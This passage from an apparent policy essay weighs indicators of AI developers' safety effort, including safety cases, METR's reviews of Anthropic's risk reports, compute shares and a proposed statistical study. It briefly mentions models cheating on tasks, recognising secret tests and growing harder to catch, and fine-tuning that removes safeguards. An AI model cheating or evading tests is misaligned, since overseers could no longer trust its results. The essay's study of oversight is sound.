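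British law has required safety cases from the operators of offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. In AI, such requirements come mostly from companies' own policies. Google DeepMind committed in 2025 to reviewing a safety case before releasing a model that reaches one of the company's danger thresholds, and before some large internal uses. Anthropic's policy requires a risk report every three to six months, which serves a similar purpose.

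Safety cases fit frontier AI better than a fixed test in one respect, because they can include evidence of any kind, from cheating rates to building security. They also force a developer to state its assumptions. But a long argument can hide weak steps. If a case depends on five independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%.

Outsiders can judge a safety case only if they see the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic gave the reviewers a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. The risk report still relied substantially on evidence the public cannot see, including internal tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

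The problem was worse in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR noted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on points where experts might disagree.

### The indicators side by side

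The ratings below are judgments from the evidence above.

| Indicator | Does it track risk? | Can outsiders check it? | Is it hard to game? | Does it warn early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating rate | Partly, for one kind of fault | Yes, for any model they can use | Fairly, if tests stay secret and models don't recognise them | Before release, if testers get access |
| Effort to defeat safeguards | Well, for misuse | Yes, with skilled testers | Fairly | Before release, with access |
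| Cost of undoing safety training | Well, for open-weight or stolen models | Easily for open-weight models only | Fairly, if testers vary the attack | Before release, with access |
| Incident counts | Well, if companies search equally hard | Only for public incidents | No | Late, except for near misses |
| Figures on agent oversight | Partly | Only from inside the company | No, without planted tests | Yes |
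| Staffing and reviewers' time | Loosely | Only with company records | No | Yes |
| Safety's share of publications | Very loosely | Easily | No | No |
| AI Safety Index | Loosely | Mostly | Partly | Slowly |
| Safety case | Well, if the evidence is strong | Only from inside the company | Depends on the reviewers | Before release |
| Safety share | Loosely | The total, more easily than the safety part | No, without audits | Yes, before results exist |

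The safety share does worse than direct tests on the first three questions, but it can give an earlier warning. A company decides how to divide its chips months before the research produces anything to test, so a sharp cut can signal trouble while every test result still looks good. Staffing figures can also give early warning, and they include people whose safety work needs few chips.

### Reading a falling share

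Suppose two companies each cut the share of research compute they spend on safety from 6% to 3% in a year. Independent testers measure how often each company's newest model cheats on secret tasks and how many chip-hours of fine-tuning it takes to remove the model's safeguards.

| | Both companies, last year | Company A, now | Company B, now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share of research compute | 6% | 3% | 3% |
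| Cheating rate | 4% | 4% | 12% |
| Chip-hours to undo safeguards | 35 | 350 | 10 |

Company A may have found methods that need less compute, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. Company A's research compute may also have grown so fast that 3% of it is more compute than 6% was last year. A regulator should ask which explanation is right, but has no strong reason to intervene.

At company B, all three indicators have worsened. Growth in total compute could still explain the falling share, but B isn't keeping its models as safe as before, whatever it spends on safety. This would justify a closer inspection and perhaps a delay to the next model. Thresholds on such indicators could also serve as the trigger in IFP's conditional approach to pacing.

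The harm from cheating by company A's models could grow even if their cheating rate stays the same. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute has warned this could happen as models become more capable. A more capable model may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect and do more damage. Greater use could also increase the harm. If A's customers gave its agents 10 million tasks last year and 40 million this year, a constant 4% rate would mean cases of cheating rose from 400,000 to 1.6 million.

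If a company's share rises while its results get worse, it may be wasting compute, or it may have found a serious fault and sensibly moved chips to fix it. The second explanation is more likely if the results worsened first and improved after the extra compute arrived.

### Does the share add anything?

For a regulator that already had good test results, incident reports and safety cases, the safety share would be worth collecting only if it improved predictions. Nobody can test this yet, because the published figures cover one company, Anthropic, for one week. To compare companies, they would all need to use the same definition of safety compute and the same denominator, and auditors would need to check both.

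There is a precedent for the access this would take. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. Researchers could ask the same five companies for their safety shares every quarter for two years and test each new model with tasks that the companies had never seen. They would then estimate:

next model's result = a + b × current indicators + c × safety share

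Here a is a constant, b is the weight on what regulators would know without the share, and c is the weight on the share. The researchers would fit the equation to some of the data and use it to predict the rest. If adding the share cut the typical error in predicting cheating rates from 10 percentage points to 9, the share would hardly be worth an audit. A cut from 10 to 5 would be a strong argument for collecting it.

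Five companies are too few to compare at a single point in time. With five data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Companies also differ in staff, methods and culture, any of which could produce both a high safety share and better models. Tracking each company over time would remove the effect of differences that stay constant, although a company's results in successive quarters are not fully independent.

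The researchers should also allow for delay, because long-term safety research may improve a model released 18 months later. A study of only the next release could therefore wrongly conclude that the share was useless. The clearest evidence would come from a sudden change imposed from outside, such as a new legal minimum that forced some companies to raise their shares and left others alone. If the first group's models then improved faster than the second group's on tests that no company had seen, and faster than their own earlier results predicted, the share would contain information that the other indicators lack.
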